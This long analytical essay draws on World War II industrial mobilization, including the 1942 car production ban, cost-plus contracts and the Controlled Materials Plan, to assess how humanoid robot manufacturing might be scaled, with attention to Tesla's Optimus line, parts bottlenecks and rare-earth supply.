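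The ban released materials as well as factories. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, reports that in 1939 the car industry used 18 percent of the country's steel, 80 percent of its rubber, 34 percent of its lead, and 10 to 14 percent of its copper, tin and aluminum. The ban also released the tool and die makers who would otherwise have prepared the next year's models.

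The ban's effect on suppliers may have been just as important. *The Production Record* found that many small firms had preferred civilian orders to aircraft work, but after February 1942 carmakers had no civilian orders to offer. The ban also applied to every carmaker at once, so none had to worry about losing customers to rivals while making tanks.

Most war production came after the ban. By Pearl Harbor, the United States had finished only one in 12 of the planes it built between 1940 and the end of the war, and had done barely 5 percent of its defense spending for the period (Field, 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). This timing does not prove that the ban caused the increase, since the United States also entered the war and the government ordered far more weapons.

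Consumers gave up less than the ban might suggest. Officials restricted nonessential construction from October 1941, and annual housing starts fell from 619,500 in 1941 to 138,700 in 1944. Yet Rockoff (2025) points out in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* that total consumption, adjusted for prices, was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. Price controls and rationing make this comparison uncertain, but the cuts clearly fell most heavily on durable goods such as cars, and people could drive an old car for another three years.

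### How much capacity was new

The country built many new factories, including Ford's Willow Run, in addition to the better-known conversion of car plants. By Field's estimate, government-owned plants and equipment added 8 percent to the country's manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. These figures include machinery inside private factories as well as new buildings. Still, conversion could not have supplied all of the aircraft industry's roughly twelvefold growth in floor space.

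Converted factories also needed new tools. *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (Conversable Economist, 2023) excerpts Field's work, which describes mass production of tanks and aircraft as relying overwhelmingly on single- or special-purpose machine tools. Companies scrapped most of these tools when they returned to civilian production. If car plants had already contained most of the equipment they needed for war production, they would have had fewer special tools to scrap.

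The halt in car production therefore supplied less of the wartime capacity than the phrase "converted car factories" implies. It probably contributed most by freeing the car companies' production engineers, toolmakers and suppliers, who could equip a new building as well as an old one.

### Rising output and falling productivity

*The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) in American manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or almost a fifth in total. Between 1941 and 1944 it fell by 3.7 percent a year, which is the better figure for judging the expansion because in 1945 factories were also closing down their war work.

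Output can rise fast while productivity falls if companies add workers and machines even faster. Suppose an industry increases its hours of work by 60 percent and its capital by 40 percent. With Field's weights of 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for capital, its combined inputs grow by about 54 percent. If output grows by only 25 percent, productivity falls by nearly a fifth.

Field's main explanation is the sudden change of products. Factories replaced machines that worked well with newly designed ones, and workers and managers had to learn to make unfamiliar products. Shortages and hoarding then kept interrupting production. Productivity improved between 1942 and 1943 as people gained experience, but fell again in 1944 when a second round of new products arrived. Rockoff repeats Field's peacetime example, Ford's replacement of the Model T with the Model A in 1927. Ford's output fell from about 1.55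 million cars to 400,000 in a year, but by February 1929 it had sold a million of the new model.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that B-17s and other planes took fewer and fewer hours to build. Field reconciles the two by imagining an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s more cheaply each month, stops to retool, and then builds B-29s at a much higher cost, which also falls. Production of each plane would improve steadily, but whether the economy had become more efficient by the end would depend on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, but it also flew farther and carried a bigger load.

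Field's numbers are weakest in how they value munitions, which made up roughly 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944 but had no ordinary market price. Field adjusts their value using the prices of consumer goods. If weapons became cheaper relative to those goods, real output was higher than Field estimates and productivity fell by less. The official statistics are no better, because government statisticians assumed that munitions prices stayed flat. Field accepts that the year-to-year wartime figures are less certain than the comparison between 1941 and 1948, which shows productivity falling by 1.4 percent a year.

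The longer comparison depends on whether capital includes government-owned plants. Field's 2018 estimate included only private plants and equipment, whose value grew by 3.9 percent a year. Output grew by 1.98 percent a year and hours by 1.94 percent, so productivity fell by 0.55 percent a year. Adding government-owned plants raises the growth of capital to 6.75 percent a year, which alone accounts for the larger fall in productivity of 1.4 percent. Some of those plants were of little use by 1948, so the larger fall partly reflects investment in factories for weapons the country no longer wanted.

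The economist Robert Gordon disagrees with Field about the war's effects. In passages Field quotes from a 2016 book, Gordon calls the case for a wartime "economic miracle" overwhelming and argues that firms kept what they had learned because "people do not forget". Field replies that most of the lessons were about particular products, such as Liberty ships, which the country soon stopped making.

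For robots, the losses during the changeover matter more than the lasting benefits. Field's account of those losses is convincing even if 5.1 percent is too high, because the Model A changeover shows the same pattern without the problems of wartime prices. Companies that switched from cars to robots would lose output at first and then improve quickly, unless they kept changing the robot's design. AI could shorten delays caused by inexperience, but it could help less with missing parts.

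Field's findings also show that much of the growth in munitions came from taking workers, materials and suppliers away from other products. Robot makers could grow in the same way for a while, but once they had taken over the available car plants, they would have to build new factories.

### Who would give up cars for robots

In China, perhaps no car plant would have to stop production to make room for robots, because a company in a hurry can build a new factory there about as fast as an American company can refit a car plant. Denain and Rivière put the usual construction time at 10 to 12 months, but Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8.

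Western companies build more slowly, so they have more to gain from conversion, but some people would have to go without new cars. Converting half of the world's car plants would cut production by about 45 million cars a year. As in the war, people could keep their old cars for longer, which makes this an easier sacrifice than most. But without a ban on civilian production, the shortage would raise the price of new cars and reward the carmakers that kept producing them, so each conversion would make the next one more expensive.

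Carmakers would need little persuasion to switch to making robots if each robot could do $240,000 worth of manual work a year, as Forethought's calculation assumes. Persuading them would be hardest earlier, while the robots are still unproven, because a carmaker would have to give up reliable income for uncertain orders.

A ban on car production today would free fewer useful resources than the 1942 ban did. Robot makers could use the steel, electronics, batteries and floor space. But body presses would be of little use because robots contain hardly any large sheet-metal parts, and few car suppliers make the small precision reducers that robot joints need.

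### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would stop making the Model S and Model X at its plant in Fremont, California, and use the space for its humanoid robot, Optimus. The last of these cars left the line on May 9, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026).

Tesla gave up very little. Digital Today (2026) reported that the line could make 100,000 cars a year but that recent sales were about 30,000, less than 2 percent of Tesla's current annual sales. Most of the line's capacity was idle, similar to the situation Reuther described.

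However, Tesla stripped out the old line, which took 46 days according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla clears out the Model S line*. In July Tesla reported that construction for Optimus had begun after that work. On October 21 it announced that production had started, about five and a half months after the last car. This is slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for a refit, although Tesla had been preparing since at least January and the line was still far from full speed. The company mainly reused the building, its power supply and an experienced workforce nearby.

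Planned and achieved output are still far apart:

| | Planned | Achieved or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fremont | 1 million robots a year | Production started by October 2026, output undisclosed |
| Texas | 10 million a year in the long term | Under construction in early 2026 |
| Tesla's weekly output | 20,000 | Several hundred in September 2026 |
| Deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | None expected before then |

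The plans for the two sites come from Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots* (2026), and Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the Texas line as under construction. The September figure comes from Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), which also reports that the robots' hands were breaking and that suppliers could not keep up. 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, gives the delivery date and reports Musk's view that 20,000 a week is at least another year away. The October announcement contained no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

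The planned figure for Fremont happens to match Todd's assumption that a converted car plant keeps half its capacity by weight. A line for 100,000 average cars would handle 150 million kilograms a year, and half of that makes about 940,000 robots of 80 kilograms each. Tesla's engineers apparently think a converted line can produce robots at this density. Five hundred robots a week is 26,000 a year, under 3 percent of the line's planned capacity.

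Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, blames Optimus's slow start on its parts. On a mid-2026 investor call, he called the robot the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up, because everything in it is new. Tesla could use existing suppliers for its electric cars' wheels, mirrors and windshields, but for Optimus it had to create a supply chain or make the parts itself. According to 易, Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the slowest of them to limit the rate of production. The hands, with their custom gears, are the hardest. Like the crankshaft lathes of 1942, they are a small part of the total that can hold up everything else, and closing a car line doesn't help supply them.

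## Cost-plus contracts and publicly funded plants

Before a factory can make robot gears or aircraft engines in quantity, someone has to pay for its machines without knowing what the product will cost to make or how long demand will last. In 1940 American aircraft makers expected plenty of orders but did not want to take that risk. They could not estimate the cost of building planes on assembly lines because they had never done it. Design changes could make expensive tools useless. The country was still at peace, and if the emergency ended soon, a company that had expanded might be left with a huge plant and no orders.

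### The contract stoppage of 1940

Until June 1940, the law limited profits on government aircraft contracts to 12 percent of cost. On June 28 Congress lowered the limit to 8 percent, and manufacturers promptly refused to sign contracts, which looked to many people like a strike against the government. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the War Department's negotiators had been ready since June 15. Yet seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, they had signed contracts for only 33.

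A limit on profit hurts a company most when costs are uncertain, because the company bears the whole loss if costs run high but keeps only part of the gain if they run low. Suppose a company expects a plane to cost $100,000 and agrees to a price of $108,000. If the plane costs $130,000, the company loses $22,000. If it costs only $80,000, the company would have earned $28,000 without a limit, but an 8 percent limit lets it keep just $6,400.

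The manufacturers were even more insistent about taxes on new plants. They said the existing rules would make them take 16 to 20 years to deduct the cost of a plant from their taxable profits. They wanted to deduct it in five years, or less if the emergency ended sooner. For a $10 million plant, that meant deducting $2 million a year instead of about $500,000. Under the old rules, a company whose orders stopped after five years would still have $7.5 million to deduct and perhaps no profits to deduct it from.

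Roosevelt and the armed services thought this reasonable. In early October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the five-year write-off. Even then, some manufacturers had so many lucrative British orders that they were not eager for American ones.

The dispute held up contracts for more than three months but probably delayed production by less. In late July the major manufacturers agreed to start expanding, and on August 15 the War Department authorized them to buy tools and materials before they had contracts. The tools and materials cost more than the new buildings.

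### Who paid for the plants

The write-off made expansion cheaper, but companies still had to raise the money to build. Many companies and banks would not take even the remaining risk. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt write in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* that businessmen commonly feared flooded postwar markets even after the United States entered the war, and that this fear held back new capacity.

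The government therefore took over most of the risk. A company that wanted to own its plant could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. A company could also borrow under a contract in which the government promised to repay the full cost of the plant in at most five annual installments. The government then became the owner, unless the company chose to buy the plant. Most often the government built the plant itself, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, and leased it to a company to run.

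By February 1941, federal money for new aircraft plants was almost ten times the private investment. From 1940 to 1945, the government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in them. Most of the money that the Army Air Forces oversaw went to machinery, and about a third went to buildings.

Car companies received a large part of this money. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together got more than $922 million for aircraft plants and equipment, while the three best-funded aircraft companies got $828 million. Before the stop order, no carmaker would convert its own factories while its rivals kept selling cars, so the switch to aircraft relied partly on new plants and tools that the government bought for the carmakers.

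Public funding also let construction start long before private investors could have been confident of a return. New assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane. A company paying for such a plant itself would have had to bet in 1940 or 1941 on what the armed forces would want in 1943.

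The government paid for some plants that turned out to be of little use. By the end of 1943, the country clearly had more munitions plants than it needed. A New Orleans plant built for Higgins Aircraft cost over $23 million and produced two cargo planes before the war ended. Private investors would probably have avoided some of that waste, but they would also have built less of the capacity that the country did use.

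### Three contracts and one overrun

Paying for the plant did not settle who would pay if the planes cost more than expected. In this example, the government and a manufacturer expect a job to cost $100 and agree on a $6 profit. The table shows the manufacturer's profit or loss if the job costs $90 or $130 instead.

| Contract | Result at a cost of $90 | Result at a cost of $130 | Government pays at $130 |
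| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed price of $106 | $16 profit | $24 loss | $106 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $6 | $6 profit | $6 profit | $136 |
| Cost plus 6 percent of cost | $5.40 profit | $7.80 profit | $137.80 |

With a fixed price, the overrun would wipe out the expected profit on four such jobs. A fixed fee removes that danger, but the manufacturer gains nothing by saving money. The percentage contract costs the government only $1.80 more than the fixed fee in this example, but the manufacturer earns another six cents for every extra dollar of cost, so it has a reason to raise costs.

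The government had used percentage contracts widely in the First World War. *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser, 1984) describes them as very effective at winning over reluctant manufacturers. They also let builders start before detailed plans were ready. But a conference of federal departments warned in July 1917 that contractors would be tempted to inflate their costs, and as costs soared, some officials came to suspect they were. Congress banned percentage contracts for federal housing work in 1918 and for war contracts generally early in the Second World War. In December 1941 Roosevelt allowed agencies to skip advertising and competitive bids, but the ban on percentage contracts remained.

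Fixed-price contracts suited the new weapons badly because they specified every detail in advance. Bokel and Clark, in *Acquisition in World War II*, call cost plus a fee the most common wartime arrangement, since it let a manufacturer recover its expenses when the work changed repeatedly. Their description could include percentage fees, though, so it is a poor guide to how much the government bought under fixed-fee contracts. Fixed-fee contracts made up almost three-quarters of Navy construction by value. Their share of all procurement was probably lower, because construction crews often had to start before the plans were complete, whereas a factory that had already made a thousand engines could quote a fixed price for the next thousand.

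### How much the protection cost

A fixed fee gives a company no incentive to reduce costs, as the wartime article *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War* argues, but aircraft costs still fell. *The Production Record* gives the average cost of a B-24 as $304,391 in 1942 and $215,516 in 1945, a fall of 29 percent, although most models were becoming larger and more complex. It attributes the fall to mass production and to the government's constant supervision and renegotiation of contracts.

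Fixed-price contracts could have been wasteful too, because production costs were falling. The average B-29 cost $605,360 in 1944 and $509,465 in 1945. If the government had agreed to pay the 1944 cost for the 1945 planes, it would have overpaid by almost $96,000 each. Falling costs don't prove that cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts were efficient, however, since practice would have made planes cheaper under any contract.

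Direct evidence of abuse is limited. Congressional investigators looked for companies gouging the government and found some, but Bokel and Clark think patriotism kept the number down. Patriotism might not restrain companies in the same way during a robot build-up.

More recent experience also suggests that contract type matters less than the incentives imply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 21 weapons programs and found that contract type made no difference to how well the programs kept to their cost and schedule estimates, according to HSToday, a security trade publication. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because officials may choose cost-type contracts for the programs that are hardest to estimate.

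According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aircraft industry, the military planned after the war to start a program with a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract while estimates could still be wrong by 30 percent or more. It would then negotiate fixed prices for later batches, when experience had made costs more predictable. The same sequence would make sense for robots, whose early costs are at least as uncertain.

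### Money for robots in 2026

Whoever builds robot factories will face risks similar to those the aircraft makers faced. Nobody knows what a good humanoid will cost to make in the millions, and its design could change soon after the factory opens. The risk of demand ending is milder, because people will want physical work done indefinitely, whereas a bomber plant was bound to lose most of its business when the war ended. Investors in robots have to worry more about demand arriving late or going to a rival's design.

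Denain and Rivière assume that if robots became able to do most manual work, capital would "essentially no longer be a constraint". This is plausible, since Forethought estimates that such a robot could pay for itself in five months. Even if it took 20 months, investors would want to buy one.

Customers still buy humanoids mostly for research and marketing. Denain and Rivière find that this has given companies little reason to invest in highly automated production lines or an efficient supply chain. By contrast, customers buy four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Manufacturers worldwide made about 81,000 of these robots in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90 percent less than the American company Boston Dynamics does.

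The largest production figures for humanoids are plans that companies can drop, unlike firm orders, which oblige a customer to pay. Tesla's figures for Fremont and Texas, for example, are targets for its own factories, though its spending on those factories is a more serious commitment. Tesla can start without an outside buyer because it can use the first robots itself, but this doesn't protect its suppliers. A supplier that had built enough capacity for Tesla's planned weekly output would have used only a few percent of it in September 2026.

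### The parts supplier's position

Makers of reducers, the precision gears in robot joints, face this problem. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them depending on its design, but Denain and Rivière note that the number could triple or more if the industry adopts hands as complex as Tesla's. The extra reducers would be much smaller than those in the arms and legs, so existing production lines might not be suitable for making them. But better software already lets robots with simple grippers do some precise work, and if that trend continues, a company that has built a line for finger reducers may have no buyers.

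Suppose such a line costs $100 million and earns $40 million a year after running costs. If the hand stays in production for five years, the supplier earns $200 million, a gain of $100 million. If the robot maker switches to a gripper after two years, the supplier earns $80 million and loses $20 million. At even odds, the average gain is $40 million. An investor with shares in many suppliers should like those odds, but a small gear maker that has borrowed the $100 million could go bankrupt.

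The robot maker could solve this problem by promising to cover the supplier's loss. It would pay $20 million in the bad case and nothing in the good one, or $10 million on average. Leaving a finished robot factory idle for lack of gears would probably cost it far more. The example leaves out the chance that both companies fail together, but it shows why suppliers may be unwilling to build even when there is enough capital. In the summer of 1940, manufacturers were refusing the terms even though Congress had already voted the money.

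Not every supplier needs such a promise. Denain and Rivière consider reducer makers' existing expansion plans consistent with at least doubling output by 2028 and quadrupling it by 2030. Chinese firms in particular accept low margins and invest aggressively. If demand surged, Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in output is plausible. Guarantees would be most useful for the part of that increase that suppliers would not risk on their own.

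Some established suppliers may not want the whole market to grow quickly. In early 1940 the propeller maker Hamilton Standard told the Army's air arm that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers and had no interest in bringing in other companies. Officials often had to press such firms hard. Nash-Kelvinator, a maker of cars and refrigerators, eventually produced 158,134 propellers under license from Hamilton Standard, which made 233,021 itself. Robot makers have no officials pressing suppliers for them, but they could pay for licenses, finance new suppliers or make the parts themselves.

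### Guarantees from AI companies and governments

AI companies would have a strong reason to offer guarantees if robots were the main limit on what their systems could do. The closest wartime precedent is British and French spending on American aircraft plants before the American program was under way. By February 1941 the two countries had committed more than $123 million to extending plants and speeding up production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that their funding brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. A customer that needs a product badly enough can evidently pay for a supplier's factory without owning the supplier or having legal authority over it.

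An order for a million robot reducers protects a gear maker only if the customer still has to pay after changing the design. The supplier would be safer if the customer paid for the gear-making machines at the start, or owned them and leased them out as the Defense Plant Corporation did. Cash in advance would also help. A law of June 1940 allowed the American government to pay up to 30 percent of a contract's cost before delivery, so that companies could buy land and equipment.

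A private guarantee is risky because the customer might run out of money. Britain nearly had by the end of 1940, and the United States took over much of the cost of supplying it through the Lend-Lease program. An AI company that had bet heavily on robots would be most likely to fail if the robots fell short of expectations, which is when its suppliers would need it to pay. A company with large profits from software would be a safer guarantor, and several customers sharing the commitment would be safer still.

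A rich country's government could cover much bigger losses. But in 1940 the American government was paying for weapons it expected to need itself, and Congress still took more than three months to settle the terms. Most buyers of general-purpose robots would be private companies, so legislators might ask why taxpayers should bear the risk of factories whose owners expect to become very rich. They might agree to cover losses if they wanted robots for defense or feared falling behind another country. Otherwise, governments would probably start funding factories later than AI companies and offer less than they did in the war.

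AI could reduce some of the risk that guarantees would have to cover. It could test more designs in simulation before anyone buys tools, and estimate costs from the complete list of parts. But AI that improves robot designs quickly would also make existing production lines obsolete sooner. Suppliers could accept that if each line earned back its cost within a year or so, which high early prices for scarce parts might make possible. It would be much harder to accept if new lines took two years to reach full output.

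A supplier whose customer pays for everything still has to get the machines. If dozens of gear makers receive guarantees in the same month, they will all order grinding machines from the same few toolmakers, and the guarantees will not determine whose order comes first.

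## Central control of materials and priorities

In the first half of 1942, the US armed services and other government buyers signed more than $100 billion of war contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in any earlier year. Manufacturers were glad to sign, but the contracts did not come with steel, copper, aluminum or parts, and together they called for more than industry could make. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history, describes the conflicts that followed. Merchant ships took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminum from aircraft. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks because the officials who ordered the tanks didn't know the country needed locomotives more. Builders used up scarce metal on new factories that could never get enough materials to run.

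### Why priority ratings stopped working

The government's first remedy, starting in the summer of 1940, was to rate military orders by priority and require manufacturers to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings were A, B and C, with ten steps in each. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), officials tended to give everything the top rating so that nobody could blame them for a late project. Contractors could also apply their rating to any materials they thought they needed. When too many orders had reached A-1, officials split it into ten grades, and later they added AA and AAA above it.

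Suppose a mill has 100 tons of steel and customers with the top rating have ordered 150. The rating puts them ahead of a toaster maker, but it doesn't determine which 50 tons of military orders should wait. Because a high rating didn't guarantee supplies, it became known as a "hunting license". By June 1942, manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 applications a week for help in getting supplies.

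Gropman notes that the War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942, had the legal power to make any producer accept war orders and to requisition property. But its chairman, Donald Nelson, left purchasing to the Army and Navy because he thought taking it over would slow production. The Board could therefore ration metal while the services kept ordering more weapons than the available metal could make.

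The War Production Board's first attempt at full rationing, the Production Requirements Plan, had each plant report its orders, stocks and needs so that the Board could decide how much metal to give it. Critics pointed out that companies making parts seldom knew which weapons the parts would end up in. The Board also had too few staff to run the plan, and replaced it within a year.

### The feasibility dispute

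No rationing system could have met the targets of early 1942. In March the Board's Planning Committee, a small group of economists and other advisers with no administrative power, warned that the combined programs were too large. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, records how the Army's supply program for 1942 changed:

| Date in 1942 | Army supply program for the year |
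| --- | --- |
| February 1 | $62 billion |
| April 6 | $45 billion |
| May 29 | $38 billion |
| September 1 | $40 billion |
| November 12 | $31 billion |

The last figure is roughly what the country actually produced for the program.

Plans for 1943 were just as unrealistic. In September the committee's economists sent a report to Nelson and to General Somervell, who ran Army supply. HistoryNet describes Nelson as vindicated and Somervell as furious. On October 6 the committee's chairman, Robert Nathan, told the Board that the $115 billion program for 1943 was impossible. The military eventually conceded that its targets should not be far above the estimated maximum.

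Impossible production targets led factories to run ahead on items that were easy to make and fall behind on hard ones, so the country accumulated incomplete weapons. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels.

President Roosevelt was part of the problem. In January 1942 he called for 125,000 planes in 1943. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces history, Nelson reported in August that 92,000 was the best estimate. On October 1 Roosevelt repeated the original goal anyway. The schedule for 1943 later came down to 86,000.

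### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, designed under Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined it from the Army-Navy Munitions Board. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Eberstadt expected that control of these metals would be enough to steer the rest of the war economy. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gives instructions for the first steps, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the whole sequence:

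1. Manufacturers prepared a bill of materials for each product. It listed the weight of each metal needed, including scrap and rejected parts, and how many months before completion the metal had to arrive.
2. Each claimant agency, such as the War Department, the Navy Department or the Maritime Commission, used these bills to work out how much metal its programs needed, and submitted a claim.
3. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
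4. The agencies cut their programs to fit and divided their allotments among their main contractors.
5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors, who did the same. An allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, traveled with each order.
6. Mills filled orders that carried an allotment number and reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

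Suppose the Army wants 1,000 trucks that each take two tons of steel. It claims 2,000 tons and receives 1,700, so it reduces the order to 850 trucks, and nobody starts work on the other 150. The truck maker keeps 1,000 tons for its own work and passes 700 to the companies that make axles and frames.

For the last quarter of 1943, agencies claimed 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel. The committee allotted 16.9 million, about 10 percent more than the expected supply, possibly to keep the mills under pressure. Companies that made common products for many customers received their metal directly from the Board because nobody could trace each item to one agency. Seven agencies made claims at first, but the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen by August 1943. Even the secret atomic bomb project used the plan, according to *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's history.

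### What the plan improved and what it missed

The plan stopped agencies from promising the same ton of steel to several contractors. It also made them choose among their programs before the metal left the mill, when they could still easily change their minds.

It did much less for parts. A shipyard could have plenty of steel and still lack valves or motors. Parts makers continued to work from priority ratings, and when they had too many top-rated orders they filled them by date. The Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent. By late 1942 the Board was directly scheduling a few of the scarcest items, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it extended this to more parts. It also tried to have contractors trace parts through every subcontractor to the finished weapon, but simplified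 that system in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unmanageable.

Authority within the Board was also split between Eberstadt, who controlled the metals, and Charles E. Wilson of General Electric, who controlled production schedules. Wilson reportedly complained that Eberstadt's aluminum arrived in shapes that aircraft factories could not use. In February 1943, before the plan had started, Nelson put Wilson in charge of both jobs and dismissed Eberstadt. The Army and Navy wanted to abolish the Board, and *Production in U.S.*, a newspaper report from that month, quotes Nelson as saying he was "fighting for my life".

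Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to explain the surge in American munitions output that many historians have credited to it. The plan became compulsory in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, output growth for most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. The metals it controlled were also no longer very scarce by mid-1943. Copper production peaked in June because orders were falling, and agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel that the War Production Board allotted them that summer.

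This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge, but weaker evidence against central control in general, because other forms of control came earlier. The ban on civilian cars and the cuts to the Army's program date from 1942. Those cuts removed impossible orders, which is probably part of the reason metal was easier to get in 1943. In aircraft production, a special unit had been dividing materials among programs since May 1941 and eventually employed more than 3,000 people.

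### The parts that would run short

Robot makers are more likely to run short of parts than of metal, and parts shortages were the problem that the wartime plan handled worst. Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots at six per robot, the number in their example. Output of about 2 million cycloidal reducers, at four per robot, gives the same limit. They estimate that there are enough strain wave reducers, a compact type used in wrists and fingers, for 1 million robots, which implies 12 per robot from an output of 12 million.

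These ceilings assume that robot makers get every reducer in the world, although factory arms and other machines need them too. Still, 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so production is far below the limit. Denain and Rivière consider 10- to 30-fold growth in reducer output plausible in a surge of demand, and that would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducer makers have to cut the gears to within micrometers, but they don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do.

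Other parts would then have to grow as well. Dividing those robot totals by Denain and Rivière's ceilings shows by how much:

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 5 million | Growth needed for 15 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 10 times | 30 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 5 times | 15 times |
| Torque sensors and precise position encoders | 1,250,000 | 4 times | 12 times |
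| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 2 times | 6 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |

If reducer output rose tenfold and sensor output stayed the same, production would stop at 1.25 million robots, and three-quarters of the reducers would be left over. The estimates for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because companies publish little about how many they make. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that they hardly limit production.

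The same arithmetic can be used to test whether company plans are feasible. If Tesla's robot used six planetary reducers, the million robots a year that Tesla plans to build at Fremont would require twice the world's current output of these reducers, and its long-term goal of 10 million a year in Texas would require 20 times as much. Tesla may use a different design, and it plans to make some parts itself. But companies will repeat the mistake of 1942 if several of them build assembly plants that count on the same future supply of gears.

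### Rare-earth magnets and export licenses

The compact electric motors in robot joints generally use strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A rule in force since April 2025 requires exporters in China to get a license for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are critical to high-performance magnets.

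The recent truce between China and the United States covers other controls. In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and extended its rules to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. It paused these measures the following month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, and on November 9, 2026 it extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause, which runs to January 27, covers exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Superhard materials matter to gear makers because they go into grinding and cutting tools. China still bans the sale of goods with military uses to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

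A license requirement is much milder than a ban, and foreign companies can still buy the metals for magnets. But a Western robot maker that planned to double its output every year would need Chinese officials to keep approving ever larger shipments. If they paused approvals for two months, the company would not have enough time to finish a factory.

### What governments could compel

The closest American equivalent to the War Production Board's authority is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It lets the president require American companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other work. The president can also fund new capacity and direct how scarce materials, services and facilities are used. The original act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

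Priority ratings can still work when only some buyers have them. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that defense contractors suffered less than other companies during the shortages of 1973 and early 1974 because their orders had priority ratings. If every robot part received a high rating, the ratings would become useless, as they did in 1942.

Recent presidents have used the Defense Production Act largely as a source of money. In October 2026, for example, the administration offered oil refineries up to $150 million, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. A president who wanted more robots could probably justify subsidizing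 them the same way.

The act's larger weakness is that an American order does not bind a gear maker in Japan or a magnet maker in China. The Japanese government has no authority over Chinese factories either. China can refuse to export magnets, but this would not make a Japanese company produce more gears. During the war, the United States and Britain shared control of some supplies through a joint committee that scheduled aircraft deliveries and a board that coordinated raw materials. But they were allies, and most of the factories supplying the aircraft were American. China and the United States are rivals that extend their trade truce a few months at a time.

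China is best placed to direct a robot supply chain. It dominates rare earths, builds factories quickly, and has parts suppliers, robot assemblers and customers in the same industrial areas. Denain and Rivière think this closeness lets Chinese firms improve their products far faster than the established Japanese gear makers, whose suppliers and customers are more spread out. The Chinese government also has great influence over bank lending, land and permits. China would still depend on foreign companies for any parts its own firms could not yet make well enough, and its ministries and provinces would have the same reason as the wartime services to exaggerate their needs.

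### What AI planning could replace

AI could do most of the calculations that overwhelmed the War Production Board. Given each robot's parts list, delivery times and current stocks, it could work out a new allocation every day instead of every quarter. It could also trace each motor to the robot that needs it, a task that clerks with paper forms couldn't keep up with.

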